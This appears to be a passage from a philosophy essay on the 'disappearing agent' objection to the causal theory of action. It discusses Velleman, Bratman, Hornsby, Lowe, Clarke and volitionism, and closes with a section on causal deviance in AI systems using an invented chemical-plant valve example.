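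This desire does not favour any particular course of action. When the addict is torn between taking the drug and staying sober, it moves him to work out which course he has better reason to take, and then adds its strength to that side. If it had been at work during the quarrel, Velleman would have asked himself whether he had good reason to break with his friend. Nobody can step back from this desire as the addict steps back from his craving, because stepping back from a motive means asking whether one has good reason to act on it, and this desire makes people ask that question.

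Baril doubts that this protects the desire from alienation, because someone might be driven by an obsessive desire to act rationally. For example, a woman might be unable to order a meal without comparing every dish on the menu, and hate this about herself. Velleman could reply that in complaining she is reasoning about how she has reason to live, so the desire motivates even her complaint. But this shows only that she cannot criticise the desire without relying on it. She may still be alienated from it, just as a man who can complain about his stammer only by stammering may still not accept his stammer.

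Mele's more basic objection is that a desire cannot be the agent. Agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things, so a desire can play the role of the agent only metaphorically. Velleman could answer that he is describing a function. Digestion consists partly in the operation of stomach acid, although the acid does not eat, and a person's deliberating might likewise consist partly in the operation of this desire. This answer makes the metaphor harmless, but it also removes the reason for wanting a single state to perform the whole function, because if the agent is a human being, many of that person's states can perform it together.

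Michael Bratman's solution takes this form. He agrees with Velleman that the standard story fails to explain self-government, but he appeals to self-governing policies, such as a policy of giving cravings no weight when deciding what to do. A person can reconsider such a policy and give it up, so Bratman is not looking for a state that nobody could disown. According to him, these policies have the "authority to speak for the agent", meaning that they help hold a person's life together over time and settle which desires the person will treat as justifying an action.

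Velleman seems right that the desire, belief and intention behind a particular action do not guarantee that the agent takes part in it fully. But it does not follow that some further state must be immune to rejection, and Bratman's proposal does not depend on that step. People may be able to reject each of their motives without being able to reject all of them at once. The addict rejects his craving because of his other attitudes, and on another day he might reject one of those because of the rest.

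People can also become alienated from their own policies. A woman who has put her work first for twenty years may come to feel that somebody else imposed the policy on her. Bratman can say that the policy has lost its authority because it no longer fits with the rest of what she cares about, but he then has to say how well a policy must fit to have authority.

### A shrinking agent

Mele thinks Velleman should have called his problem the "shrinking agent" problem, because a person who takes part in an action badly or half-heartedly is still acting. For Mele, a human agent is simply a human being who acts. The standard story is meant to explain what it is to act intentionally, and it leaves self-control, autonomy and wholeheartedness to other theories or to later additions to the standard story.

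Markus Schlosser adds that agency comes in many grades. Instinctive and highly habitual reactions are near the bottom, intentional, deliberate and self-controlled actions are in the middle, and autonomous and free actions are near the top. Dividing this range into actions with an agent and actions without one leaves only two grades and, in his view, wrongly describes the lower actions as having no agent. The unwilling addict, for example, has a good deal of control over his behaviour and uses it to get the drug. His actions are his own in a way that the movements of an anarchic hand are not.

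In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby reaches a similar verdict about the defective cases, although she rejects the standard story. A woman who regrets her motives admits that they are hers. Hornsby also describes someone who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper on the way to the bus. She hardly deliberates and expresses no deep values, yet nothing is wrong with her agency. Velleman's contrast between defective action and action par excellence has no obvious place for her actions, or for most of what people do in a day.

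Baril defends Velleman's distinction against Schlosser. Someone who controls only their body has less agency than someone who also reflects on and controls their motives, so there are two grades of agency, not just actions with more or fewer merits. But he objects to saying that nothing typically human goes on in the lower grade. Velleman's friend, for example, could reasonably ask him why he had said such hurtful things and expect an answer. In a case Baril borrows from Michael McKenna and Chad Van Schoelandt, Gluttonia eats and drinks recklessly and never considers whether she wants to be moved by these appetites, and we might blame her precisely because she does not care.

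These replies are stronger against the claim that the standard story leaves out the agent than against the claim that it leaves out something that matters about agents. Velleman later moved toward the second, more modest claim. In *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he argues that Davidson conflated acting out of a motive with acting for a reason. People can act out of a motive without acting for any reason, because being moved by something does not require treating it as a justification. In Velleman's book *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, acting for a reason depends on a constitutive aim of action, an aim that determines what counts as success in any action. On this later view, Davidson's paint drinker, who never thinks the drink worth having, has a motive but no reason.

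### A world of happenings

A. I. Melden argued in 1961 that "a happening can only produce other happenings". Desires happen in a person, so they can explain only further happenings, and the person becomes the "helpless victim" of whatever occurs in him. This objection applies to wholehearted people as much as to addicts. Thomas Nagel reached a similar picture in 1986 by imagining human life from the outside. From there, everything anyone does looks like part of a larger course of events that nobody does and that just happens.

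If this is the problem, Velleman's solution cannot work, because a desire to act in accordance with reasons would be one more happening. In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby accuses him of inconsistency. He treats Nagel's picture as a threat to agency, yet he thinks the standard story, which describes the same world of states and events, is adequate for people who are depressed or addicted, even though they do things too. She says that a state playing the agent's role brings "too little too late", because agents are full-sized human beings who are already involved in whatever leads up to their actions.

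Schlosser complained that philosophers who press this form of the objection rely on intuition, metaphor and rhetoric, and have not produced a single argument. Hu (2024), in *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency*, quotes the complaint and largely agrees that an appeal to intuition will not persuade anyone. The complaint seems fair against Melden. His principle that happenings produce only happenings assumes that an action cannot be a happening with a certain kind of cause, but that is what causal theorists take an action to be.

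Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, considers someone who decides not to take a chocolate and keeps her arm still, and someone who deliberately lets the telephone ring. Both do something intentionally without moving, so the standard story, which is about what causes bodily movements, does not cover them. Yet we explain what they do in the ordinary way. Suppose a woman spoils a show because she wants revenge on the producer. The explanation is equally good whether she puts a sleeping tablet in the star's drink or fails to turn up, and if she stays away there need be no movement for her desire to have caused. Hornsby concludes that in giving such explanations we say something about a person, namely why she did what she did, rather than why a certain event occurred.

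According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randolph Clarke replies that people who deliberately omit to do something usually have an intention not to do it, and that this intention plays a causal role. For example, the woman's intention to stay away presumably kept her from setting out for the theatre. Clarke also doubts that a theory of action must cover omissions. His reply answers the examples better than it answers the conclusion Hornsby draws from them. That conclusion conflicts less with causal theories than it seems to, because she accepts that "she did it because she wanted revenge" is a causal explanation. She denies that its truth consists in one item inside a person causing another.

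Causal theorists think that facts about people reduce to facts about what goes on in them. They can add that the agent is present throughout their account, because the desires and the body are hers. The remaining dispute is about whether the reduction is correct. Neither side can settle it by pointing out that people act, since both agree that they do.

Baril finds a milder version of the activity complaint in Frankfurt, who held that only some mental events are passive. After watching a horror film, Baril is sometimes gripped by the thought that someone is hiding in the closet and by an urge to check, so he walks over and looks. His walking is an action, but the thought and the urge came to him unbidden. He argues that they therefore cannot be what makes his walking active, and that the standard story fails to say what does. The argument assumes that a cause must itself be active to make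 its effect active. For a causal theorist, whether an event is an action depends on how it came about, just as a burn is a sunburn because the sun caused it, and the cause need not be active itself.

### Do agents compete with their mental states?

When you reach for a cup and it ends up in your hand, the possible causes include you, your wanting the cup, and the firing of neurons in your motor cortex. Himmelreich, who lists these three, assigns them to different levels of description: the individual, the mind and the nervous system. The disappearing agent objection can then be stated with two premises. The first is that agents cause the results of their actions, and the second is that if agents cause these results, mental or physical events do not. So a theory on which mental events are the causes leaves no room for the agent.

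The exclusion problem in the philosophy of mind depends on a similar premise. Many philosophers believe that brain states determine mental states but are distinct from them, and that mental states cause movements. If neural activity is enough to move the hand, the mental state seems to play no causal role. Himmelreich points out that people make the argument about agents in both directions. Melden and Richard Taylor start from the agent as a cause and infer that desires are not causes. Velleman has more recently started from nerve impulses and muscle contractions, which "crowd me out of being the cause".

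The comparison is useful because philosophers of mind have worked out several answers. The simplest is to deny that causes at different levels exclude one another. Alvin Goldman took this view in 1970, holding that an agent and her wants can both cause what she does. It is hard to see why they couldn't, since an orchestra and its players' playing can both wake the neighbours.

Another answer appeals to theories on which a cause must be proportional to its effect, including no more detail than the effect depends on. If a lift's alarm sounds whenever the load exceeds 500 kilograms, and today's load was 612, the alarm sounded because the load was over 500, not because it was exactly 612. Himmelreich proposes using such theories to build an account of agents as causes. But they may instead favour intentions as the causes. Whether the cup ends up in your hand depends on what you intend, and you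 would have been the same person if you had intended to leave it on the table, so your intention seems more proportional to the effect than you are.

Himmelreich distinguishes this argument from a bolder one, that looking for agency among mental states is a category mistake. Hornsby can be read as making either argument. Denying that causes exclude one another does not answer the bolder argument, which does not involve competition between causes.

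### What acting feels like

Hu starts from experience to try to supply the argument that Schlosser found missing. When people pick up a cup of coffee, it seems to them that they are moving their hands. Terry Horgan, whom Hu quotes, holds that we experience our behaviour as caused by ourselves and not as caused by states of ourselves, a feature he calls "self-as-source". If the standard story cannot be true of what we experience, either the story is false or we are under an illusion whenever we act.

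Helen Beebee, writing about free will, has suggested that we can live with illusions of this kind. Sticks look bent in water, and people can feel hungry just after lunch. Hu answers that sight is mostly reliable, whereas this illusion would be present whenever anyone acted. It would also undermine the causal theory's main attraction, which was to reconcile the ordinary view of action with the scientific one, because the ordinary view rests partly on how acting feels.

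Hu defends the causal theory differently, using a distinction that Horgan himself drew. An experience that does not present my movement as caused by my mental states need not present it as caused by something else. Heat does not feel like the motion of molecules, but it does not feel like the absence of that motion either, so physicists could discover that heat is molecular motion. Likewise, the feeling that I moved my hand is compatible with discovering that my moving it consists in my mental states causing it to move. Clarke argues similarly that everyone can accept agent causation in the ordinary sense that people do things by exercising their capacities, and that only the claim that agent causation is fundamental conflicts with the causal theory.

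Making a choice also makes people feel that they stand apart from their desires and can inspect and evaluate them. Hu denies that this feeling threatens the causal theory either. People who hesitate over a second drink notice that they can stand back from their desire for it, but they may do so by drawing on their other concerns, such as having to drive home. They feel apart from one desire, and the causal theory would be in trouble only if they felt apart from their whole mind. Ginet's volitionism begins from similar experiences, but he describes them as experiences of willing.

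### Is deviance a symptom of the same fault?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E. J. Lowe sees deviant causal chains as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that event-causal theories reduce actions to things that merely happen to us. Bishop reports in a review that Berent Enç instead treated deviance as a somewhat technical problem and the missing agent as a harder one, and answered them in separate chapters of his *How We Act*.

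Lowe's view has some plausibility because the two problems arise in the same places. Velleman's agent forms an intention from his reasons and then carries it out, and a causal chain can become deviant at either step. In the quarrel with his friend, Velleman's grievances turned into a resolution without his making up his mind, and one could describe this as a deviant route from reasons to an intention.

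But on the ownership reading, a solution to one problem could leave the other unsolved. The unwilling addict finds a dealer, haggles over the price and measures out a dose. His movements meet the sensitivity condition, so they are not deviant, but he disowns the motive behind them. The nervous climber might accept his wish to save himself, but his loss of grip would still not be an action.

Lowe's diagnosis is more plausible on the activity reading. The climber whose hand shakes open does nothing, and if causal theorists cannot explain why, perhaps they have lost the difference between doing something and having something happen to one. In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby argues that the right kind of causal connection between trying to raise one's arm and the arm's going up is the kind that exists when a person exercises her capacity to raise it at will. A neuroscientist who takes over the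 connection pre-empts that capacity. Hornsby admits that this account is circular but still thinks it instructive. It identifies what is missing in deviant cases but does not explain what exercising the capacity consists in.

Agent causation does not obviously solve the problem of deviance, as it should if deviance were only a symptom of the agent's disappearance. Even if the straining climber himself, rather than any of his states, had caused the signal that failed, his hand would still have jerked open by accident. Agent-causal theorists, among whom Hu counts Michael Brent, therefore still need to say how the event that an agent causes must lead to the movement, unless they hold that the agent causes the movement directly.

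Solving the problem of deviance would not automatically bring the agent back. Enç proposed that an intention causes a movement in the right way when the mechanism connecting them works as it is supposed to. In natural agents, this means doing what natural selection favoured it for doing. He defended the proposal with the example of an actor who has to appear nervous and becomes nervous because he intends to appear so. The first time, he does not appear nervous intentionally, but on later nights he relies on the effect. Enç inferred that the same causal structure can be deviant on one occasion and not on another. Bishop is unconvinced, since even on the later nights the actor's nervous behaviour is not a basic action. The actor has also acquired a further intention about how the effect will come about, which an event-causal theorist can cite.

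To answer the objection about the missing agent, Enç compared human beings with moths. A moth simply dives when it hears a high-pitched sound like a bat's sonar. A person who acts for reasons considers what would happen under each of several options and ranks the results by their own priorities, and Enç argued that a causal mechanism could do this. Bishop finds this a promising model of deliberation, but thinks it will not persuade a sceptic who believes that no event-causal mechanism could amount to a person doing something.

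Bishop therefore gives the problem of deviance more importance than Enç did. Agent-causal theorists are encouraged by the problem that deviance poses for causal theories. A clear event-causal solution would remove that encouragement by showing how certain causal processes can be an agent's control over a movement. This seems a better account than Lowe's of the connection between deviance and the disappearing agent. An unsolved problem of deviance is evidence that event-causal theories cannot say what it is to do something, and each partial solution, such as the sensitivity condition, weakens that evidence. Such solutions will not persuade philosophers like Hornsby, who think that nobody should have been looking for the agent among mental states.

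## Does a volition put the agent back?

Volitionists answer the complaint that nobody in the standard story does anything by arguing that willing is something people do, so a story that includes a volition includes somebody who wills. Whether this works depends on what makes an event a volition, and on whether the standard story leaves out somebody who acts or, as Velleman thought, somebody who accepts the motives they act on.

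### One more link in the chain

On Moore's theory, Larry's intention to visit the barber produces volitions to move his legs, and these volitions cause his legs to move. The volitions are themselves events produced by earlier events in Larry, so if Melden was right that happenings can only produce other happenings, his objection applies to them as much as to desires and intentions.

*Agency and Alienation* quotes a 1748 passage in which David Hume describes voluntary movement in terms of volitions but still leaves out the agent. Anatomists had found that a volition moves a limb only indirectly, by acting on muscles, nerves and "animal spirits", a fluid that people then thought flowed through the nerves. Hume concluded that we have no power to move our limbs, only a power to move animal spirits, which we never intend to move.

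Hornsby argues that this strange result arises because Hume's account leaves out the human being. She imagines Jane, who learns all about the electrical and chemical processes behind an arm movement from an account that never mentions the organism they occur in. Jane understands how the arm comes to rise, but not what it is for someone to raise it. Telling her that one of the events was a volition would not help, since nothing inside the skull has an arm to raise.

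A causal volitionist can answer that Larry puts his intention into effect by willing, so a volition differs from events that merely happen in him. But on this theory an event is a volition because of its causal role. If a causal role can make an event something Larry does, a defender of the standard story can say the same about the movement of his legs without positing volitions. Otherwise, the volition is also something that merely happens in him.

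Causal volitionists might instead try to show that volitions are actions by the causal theory's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an obstacle for mental acts in general. On the standard theory, deciding to go to Paris would be an intentional action only if the person already intended to decide to go to Paris, and nobody has such an intention. Mele answers that people who are deliberating intend to settle the question. Deciding settles it, so the decision is intentional under that description. Similarly, Larry's volitions might be actions because they carry out his intention to walk to the barber's.

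This is a respectable reason for calling volitions acts. But it makes a volition an act because of the intention behind it, which is also how the standard story makes a movement an act. Anyone who could not find Larry in the standard story will not find him here either. Moore's volitions may still help explain when Larry acts, since he can have an intention for weeks before he carries it out, but they do not explain what it is for Larry, rather than something in him, to move his legs.

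Moore's volitions do not help with the complaint about what acting feels like either. He thought people may keep willing a practised movement after they stop noticing that they are willing it, and an unnoticed volition cannot explain the feeling of being the source of one's movements.

### Willing as the agent's own doing

Non-causal volitionists reject the assumption behind Melden's complaint. They hold that willing is an act by its nature, so the chain that leads to a movement begins with something the agent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCann holds that every basic action is a spontaneous, creative undertaking by the agent and is intrinsically intentional, which means that it is not made intentional by anything that caused it.

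Timothy O'Connor and Randolph Clarke object that this does not explain what an agent's control consists in, because the agent merely has the volition. People have headaches too, and nobody else can have those very headaches, but people do not control their headaches simply by having them. O'Connor and Clarke ask what relation people have to their volitions that they do not have to their headaches.

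Ginet could point to the "actish" quality of willing, which headaches lack. When someone wills, it seems to them as if they are directly making something happen. But Ginet stresses the "as if". He does not think this experience literally represents the person as a cause, and he holds that people cannot be agent-causes of what they do. He also allows that direct stimulation of the brain could produce an event with this quality in someone who had no relevant desire or intention. If so, the quality could be present when the person controlled nothing, and it would at most be a sign of control.

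McCann's intrinsic intentionality seems to face the same difficulty, because brain stimulation might produce it too. This leaves only the spontaneity of the act to distinguish a volition from something that merely happens to the agent, such as a headache. Thomas Pink and David Palmer agree with McCann that active control is an irreducible part of the world.

Volitionists therefore reply to the bearer objection that there is no further explanation to give. A person does not control a volition through some further relation to it, because willing is controlling. Volitionists answer Ryle's regress in much the same way. Every theory takes something as basic. Many causal theorists do not explain what causation is, and nobody thinks this makes their theories empty.

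Causation is useful well beyond the theory of action, and there are ways to find out whether one thing causes another, whereas the irreducible activeness of volitions explains only the activeness of volitions. If stimulating someone's brain could produce an event that felt exactly like a volition but was not one, nobody could tell by introspection whether they had ever willed anything. Volitionists can accept this, but then they can no longer appeal to experience to support their view.

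Some non-causal volitionists think the causal theory is in a worse position. Ginet argues that if earlier events cause an action without determining it, whether the action occurs is a matter of chance and is not up to the agent. This argument may be a good reason to deny that earlier events cause free actions, but it does not show that an uncaused action is up to the agent, because the absence of a cause does not give the agent control.

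Ginet's view handles the complaint about experience best, because it begins with an event that feels much like the "self-as-source" Horgan described. But Ginet holds that we do not cause our actions. He therefore has to treat the feeling as Hu does, as compatible with a different account of what is going on, and a causal theorist can do the same.

### A world in which only things cause

E. J. Lowe tried to give the agent a more substantial role. His first claim in *Personal Agency* (2008) is that events never cause anything, because causing is a kind of doing, and only substances, meaning persisting things such as bombs, magnets and people, can do anything. According to Xu's *Does Agent-Causation Theory Explain Free Agency?*, Lowe takes "one event caused another" to mean that a substance brought about the second event by acting in a certain way, and that its acting in this way was the first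 event.

According to Lowe, when people say that an explosion caused a bridge to collapse, they mean that a bomb, by exploding, caused the collapse. Most causal theorists would reverse the explanation and say that the bomb caused the collapse because its explosion did. If Lowe is right, the standard story is wrong about causation in general, and desires and intentions could not cause movement even in principle.

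The next step is that a person causes things by willing, as a bomb causes things by exploding. When I raise my arm, I cause it to rise by willing to raise it. Lowe calls the rising of the arm an "action-result", to distinguish it from the action, which is my causing it to rise.

Lowe then argues that the will is not a causal power. Water exercises its power to dissolve sugar only if some sugar dissolves, but a person can will to raise an arm that does not move, so exercising the will consists just in willing. Lowe compares the will to radium's power to decay, which needs no outside trigger. Unlike radium, though, people have a choice. The will is a "two-way" power, which a person exercises in the light of reasons, by willing either to do something or not to do it.

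On this view, nothing causes a volition, not even the agent. If agents cause things only by acting, an agent could cause a volition only by performing an earlier act, and that act would need another before it. So Lowe says that agents perform their volitions and do not cause them.

In Lowe's account, reasons do not cause volitions either. He first identifies reasons for action with facts about the agent's circumstances, but later in the book he identifies them with objective needs, because needs, unlike facts, can conflict. He thinks that when desires and beliefs cause someone's behaviour, the person is not choosing in the light of them. Such behaviour may be reasonable, but Lowe does not count it as rational, and he puts the climber's loss of grip in the same group.

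Volitionism answers the complaint that the standard story of action contains only happenings. It holds that the agent causes the movement by willing, which is something the agent does.

Davidson would have asked which of his reasons Larry went to the barber for. Lowe answers that it was the reason Larry chose to act upon. Ginet gives a related answer, using the example of a woman who wants her glasses from a room where a friend is asleep. She would also like to wake her friend. According to Ginet, she goes in for her glasses if, as she enters, she remembers wanting them and intends her entering to satisfy that want. Mele and other causal theorists object that her wish to wake her friend might be what causes her to enter, while her desire for the glasses plays no part. McCann also rejects Ginet's condition, because someone can have an intention without carrying it out. Lowe faces the same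 problem. The woman may think to herself that she is going in for the glasses, and Lowe needs to say what would make it true that she chose that reason and did not merely think of it.

Xu objects to Lowe's first claim. A bomb brings down a bridge because of its properties, and a weaker bomb would have left the bridge standing. If an event is a thing's having or gaining a property at a time, Xu sees no reason to call the thing a cause but not the event. But this shows at most that events, like substances, can be causes, so it weakens Lowe's case against the standard story but does not remove the agent from Lowe's own account.

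The idea of a two-way power is also hard to make precise. *Agency as a Two Way Power*, which defends the idea, discusses an objection by Frost that every power can be exercised in trivially different ways. Someone might cry on any day of the week, but this does not make the ability to cry a seven-way power. If one description, such as "choosing", covers both willing to stand up and willing to stay seated, then the will has only one kind of exercise, like any other power. If no single description covers both, the will looks like two powers. The first option seems better for Lowe, who can say that choosing is distinctive because one could have chosen otherwise, but then "two-way" is just a name for this freedom.

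The worry that an agent's brain crowds the agent out is harder to avoid than it may seem. Lowe argues that if you had not decided to raise your arm, it would have stayed down. But if the exact pattern of neurons that fired had not done so, a slightly different pattern would probably have fired and your arm would still have gone up. He infers that the decision is not the neural event, and that the decision explains why a movement of that kind occurred while the neural event explains why this particular one did. But neurons are things too, so if only things are causes, and if, as Lowe believes, a person is not identical with her body or brain, then she and her neurons both cause her arm to rise. Lowe needs the person and her neurons to explain different things as well, and it is not clear that an argument about decisions can show that they do.

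### Who controls the will?

Lowe holds that the agent does not cause the volition, so the bearer objection seems to apply to his view as well. He answers that to exercise the power of choice is to be in control. Control over how one exercises that power would require a second power to govern the first, and a will governed by something else would no longer be a will.

Lowe is right that the demand for control has to stop somewhere, but a critic need not be asking for a second power. Suppose the movement of my hands on a steering wheel controls a car. I might still not control the car, because somebody else might be controlling my hands, so it is reasonable to ask whether the movement of my hands is an exercise of my control at all. Similarly, a critic can ask whether an uncaused choice is an exercise of control without asking for a further exercise of control.

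Lowe could reply that the cases differ because nobody else can do my willing. Another person can move my hands and they are still my hands, but someone who replaced my choice with their own would have bypassed my will. This explains why nobody else can control my volition, but not why I control it, since an event that nobody controls is also not under anyone else's control.

Lowe argues that free choices are not chance events because chance events have objective probabilities and free choices do not. On his view, an atom has a definite chance of decaying in the next hour, but there is no definite chance that an honest person will lie. He also argues that people make choices in the light of reasons, whereas atoms do not decay for reasons. This second argument is better, because control plausibly involves responding to reasons. But Lowe denies that reasons have any causal influence on the will,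 so it is hard to see what responding to them consists of.

Allen (2016), in *Power and Agency*, thinks Lowe should have said that agents cause their volitions. If I perform a dance, I cause there to be a dance. Likewise, if I perform a volition, I cause it. Willing is also a change in the agent, from not willing to willing, and changes are events. Since other events have causes, exempting volitions looks like special pleading. Allen also finds it hard to understand a power that nobody is in charge of. "Tools do not use themselves", so if the will is an instrument for making choices, somebody must use it. That somebody is the agent, who is not another power competing with the will. On Allen's view, a person makes a decision out of desires and beliefs as a carpenter makes a desk out of wood, and the desires and beliefs do not make the decision themselves.

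Lowe died in 2014 and could not reply to Allen, but the regress argument in *Personal Agency* is an obvious answer. If agents cause things only by acting, Allen's agent must do something to cause a volition. Allen accepts that the agent is a self-mover, an idea taken from Anselm, and does not need to do anything first. But if a person can cause a volition this way, there seems to be no reason why a person could not cause an arm to rise in the same way, which would make the volition unnecessary.

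Lowe comes close to this position in an earlier chapter, where he argues that people cause the movements in their basic actions directly, not by means of anything else. In a later chapter, he says that people cause these movements by willing. He admits that volitionism blocks his earlier argument but prefers volitionism on balance, because on that view every agent causes things the way a bomb does, by acting in some manner.

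Michael Brent also thinks that agents cause their movements by doing something, but he replaces willing with exerting effort. Someone carrying a heavy box upstairs exerts effort at every step, so she is involved for as long as the movement lasts, as Frankfurt thought an agent had to be. This is an advantage over a volition that merely starts a movement, but not over Ginet's volitions, which change from moment to moment. Effort is also a familiar part of experience, though it is less obvious in typing a letter than in carrying a box.

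Brent still has to say how the agent is related to the effort. If the agent causes it, we can ask again how she does so, as with Allen. If she simply exerts it, as Lowe's agents simply will, the bearer objection applies to effort. Brent can answer that exerting effort is just what it is for an agent to cause a movement, not an earlier event that she has to bring about. That would avoid the regress, but an agent-causal theorist could give the same kind of answer without mentioning effort.

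### Does the agent have to be a special kind of cause?

These disputes rest on the assumption that agents do not really cause things unless they cause them in some basic way. Clarke rejects this assumption in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*. Water dissolves sugar and wrecking balls break walls, so in the everyday sense substances cause things all the time. The question is whether a substance's causing something consists in events or states causing it. Clarke thinks a causal theorist can agree that people cause their movements and hold that this always consists in mental events causing the movements.

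Causal theorists cannot state exactly which causal chains are deviant and which amount to a person's doing something. Clarke replies that a person's causing a movement could still consist, on each occasion, in events causing it, even if nobody can define agency in these terms. The same problem arises for dissolving. Suppose the sight of water next to some sugar provokes a wizard to dissolve the sugar by magic. The water's presence caused the sugar to dissolve, but the water did not dissolve it. Nobody concludes from such cases that water must have a special way of causing things.

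Clarke's comparison raises a difficulty for Lowe in particular. If all causation is ultimately causation by substances, then an account in terms of events leaves out the water just as it leaves out the agent, and one could complain about a "disappearing solvent". Whether all causation is ultimately by substances depends on what causation is, and thinking about human action gives no special help in finding out. If instead substances are basic causes only when they are agents, somebody has to justify treating human beings as an exception to how everything else works, which Clarke thinks is a heavy burden.

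Lowe's claim about substances does not by itself put the agent back. A bomb is as much a cause as a person is, but it does nothing in the sense Melden cared about. Willing distinguishes the person from the bomb, so Lowe's answer to Melden depends on the part of the theory that the bearer objection questions.

Clarke's main target is an argument about free will by Derk Pereboom. Pereboom illustrates his response to such replies with Mark Balaguer's example of Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry and moving to New York. His reasons for each are equally strong, so he is equally likely to make either decision. In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Pereboom argues that if only events are causes, nothing settles which decision Ralph makes, because prior events do not settle it and there are no other causes. He concludes that Ralph lacks the control that moral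 responsibility requires.

Clarke answers that Ralph settles the matter by deciding. Nothing settled it before then, and nothing is left to settle afterward. Clarke adds that a decision might consist in earlier mental events causing an intention. Those events could have occurred without causing it, so they did not settle the matter, but Ralph did when he decided.

Pereboom replies that by "settling" he means exercising control, and that for people who explain action by events, control is a causal matter. Ralph's deciding does not cause itself, so it cannot be his control over whether it occurs. Pereboom thinks agent-causal theories avoid the problem, and that non-causal theories like Ginet's and McCann's do too, because they do not treat control as necessarily causal.

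This helps volitionists only if they have some other account of control. They avoid Pereboom's argument by saying that Ralph's willing is his control, which O'Connor and Clarke doubt. Clarke also argues that settling a question does not remove luck. If two worlds are exactly alike until Ralph settles on New York in one and on Mayberry in the other, the difference between them still looks like luck. This is so whether he causes his decision as a substance, and not through any event, or wills without any cause.

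We cannot tell from experience which of these views is right. Pereboom has argued elsewhere that what acting feels like supports basic agent causation. Clarke doubts this, because if people can cause things without being basic causes, it is unclear how feeling that we are causing something could show which kind of cause we are. Xu raises a similar doubt about Lowe's theory. Xu thinks Lowe's only argument for a free will is that we are sometimes aware of willing freely, and points out that this awareness might be an illusion.

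### The addict's will

So far, the missing agent has been someone who acts, but Velleman was looking for something else. As Clarke points out, Velleman never denied that the standard story gives sufficient conditions for action in the ordinary sense. Velleman later changed his terms and wrote that the standard model is "a model of activity but not of action". If volitions supply activity, they add something Velleman thought the story already included.

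His own case shows the problem. The unwilling addict fills a syringe and wills his thumb to press the plunger, and it does. On Ginet's and McCann's theories, he has acted in the fullest sense their theories recognise. But he still wants his craving not to move him and regards it as an intruder, so his volition does not supply the agent Velleman was looking for.

Frankfurt's "second-order volition" does not help volitionists put the agent back. The addict has one all along, and it is a desire rather than an act of will, so identifying with a motive in Frankfurt's sense does not involve willing anything.

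A volitionist might deny that the addict wills to take the drug. Lowe's distinction between behaviour caused by desire and action chosen for a reason suggests this reply. On this view, the craving moves the addict's hand and his will plays no part. But he found a dealer, haggled over the price and measured the dose, and he could have stopped to answer the telephone. If he did all this without willing it, one of two implausible conclusions follows. Either there are bodily actions without volitions, which volitionists deny, or he did not act, and his injecting himself is like the climber's loss of grip.

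A better reply accepts that the addict wills to take the drug but denies that he can disown his will. Cravings come over people, but willing is something they do, so "it was my will, not I" makes no sense. The addict can regret what he willed or be ashamed of it, but regret and shame assume that he willed it. I think this is right, and Velleman could accept it, since he agreed that the addict performs the action. Velleman wanted a mental state that people cannot disown because he hoped it would be present when they take part fully in their actions and absent otherwise. A volition may be impossible to disown, but the addict has one both when he injects himself and when he throws the syringe away, so having one cannot distinguish the two actions.

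Lowe could go further and say that in willing to take the drug, the addict chose to act on a reason, perhaps that it would bring relief. In that case he endorsed the craving, and calling it an intruder is an excuse. This may be true of some addicts, but it doesn't fit the quarrel in which Velleman ended a friendship without realising it. He willed each remark, and he was not giving in to anything he knew about. If volitions concern only bodily exertion, as Ginet thinks, a man who had decided to end the friendship and chose the same words could have had the same volitions. The two men differ in whether they made up their minds, which Ginet assigns to decision, not volition.

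A volition with a broader content, such as ending the friendship, would distinguish the two men, because only the second willed that. But broader contents do not help with the addict, who knows exactly what he is doing. Suppose that at noon he wills to put the syringe down and does so, and five minutes later he wills to pick it up again and does. Both acts are his, and nothing about willing makes the first represent where he stands any more than the second. To claim that the first act does, a volitionist has to appeal to what the addict cares about, or to a policy of the kind Bratman describes, and a causal theorist can add these to the standard story just as easily.

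## When is an AI system's output caused in the wrong way to be its action?

The causal theory of action defines action in terms of mental states and what they cause, not brains or muscles, so in principle it applies to machines as well as people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory implies that a being can act intentionally if it has the right functional organisation, meaning that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause suitable events in the right way. An AI system would therefore need internal states that work as beliefs and as goals or intentions, and those states would have to cause its outputs in the right way.

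Philosophers disagree about whether present systems have such states. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett hold that we can appropriately ascribe mental states to something when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour, and this view poses no obvious obstacle to saying that an AI system intends things. Most defenders of the causal theory are realists, who require internal states with the right representational contents, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them. Davidson thought that only human beings have the relevant attitudes because these require linguistic competence, but this requirement gives a better reason to exclude dogs than to exclude language models. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, so they cannot understand other minds or perform speech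 acts. If he is right, a model that writes "I will open the valve" has not promised anything, although it might still have a state that works as a goal.

Even if an AI system has a state that works as an intention, its output might not be an action if the state causes it in the wrong way, just as the climber's loss of grip was not an action.

### A valve that opens by default

In an invented example, a language model runs part of a chemical plant by writing commands to a controller that moves a valve. The valve is shut. The model forms a state that represents opening it, and we can suppose that this state works as an intention. The state leads the model to write a command, but a fault garbles the text, and the controller rejects it. The plant's engineers have set the controller to open the valve whenever it receives a command it cannot read, because they think open is the safer position,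 so the valve opens.

The state represented opening the valve, and it caused the valve to open. Without that state, the model would have written nothing and the valve would have stayed shut. But opening the valve was not the model's action, just as letting go of the rope was not the climber's.

Whether the deviance is basic or consequential depends on where the fault occurs. If the command is garbled while the network is producing the text, the model never writes the command it was going to write, and the deviance is basic. If the network writes the command correctly and a faulty cable then garbles it, the model has at least written a command, and the deviance is consequential.

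Even this assumes that writing commands is the model's basic action. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, discusses devices that translate a person's brain activity into commands for a computer. Some users report that, with practice, they stop giving the device separate mental commands, and the first user of a Neuralink implant said that he simply thought about where he wanted the cursor to go. For such a user, moving the cursor may be a basic action, and a fault in the device would be like a fault in the nerves. Yashin concludes that when agents act through machines, we can't say whether a causal chain is deviant until we decide where the system that enables them to act ends. The same seems true of the model. If the cable and the controller are part of the system through which it acts, the faulty cable produces basic deviance too.

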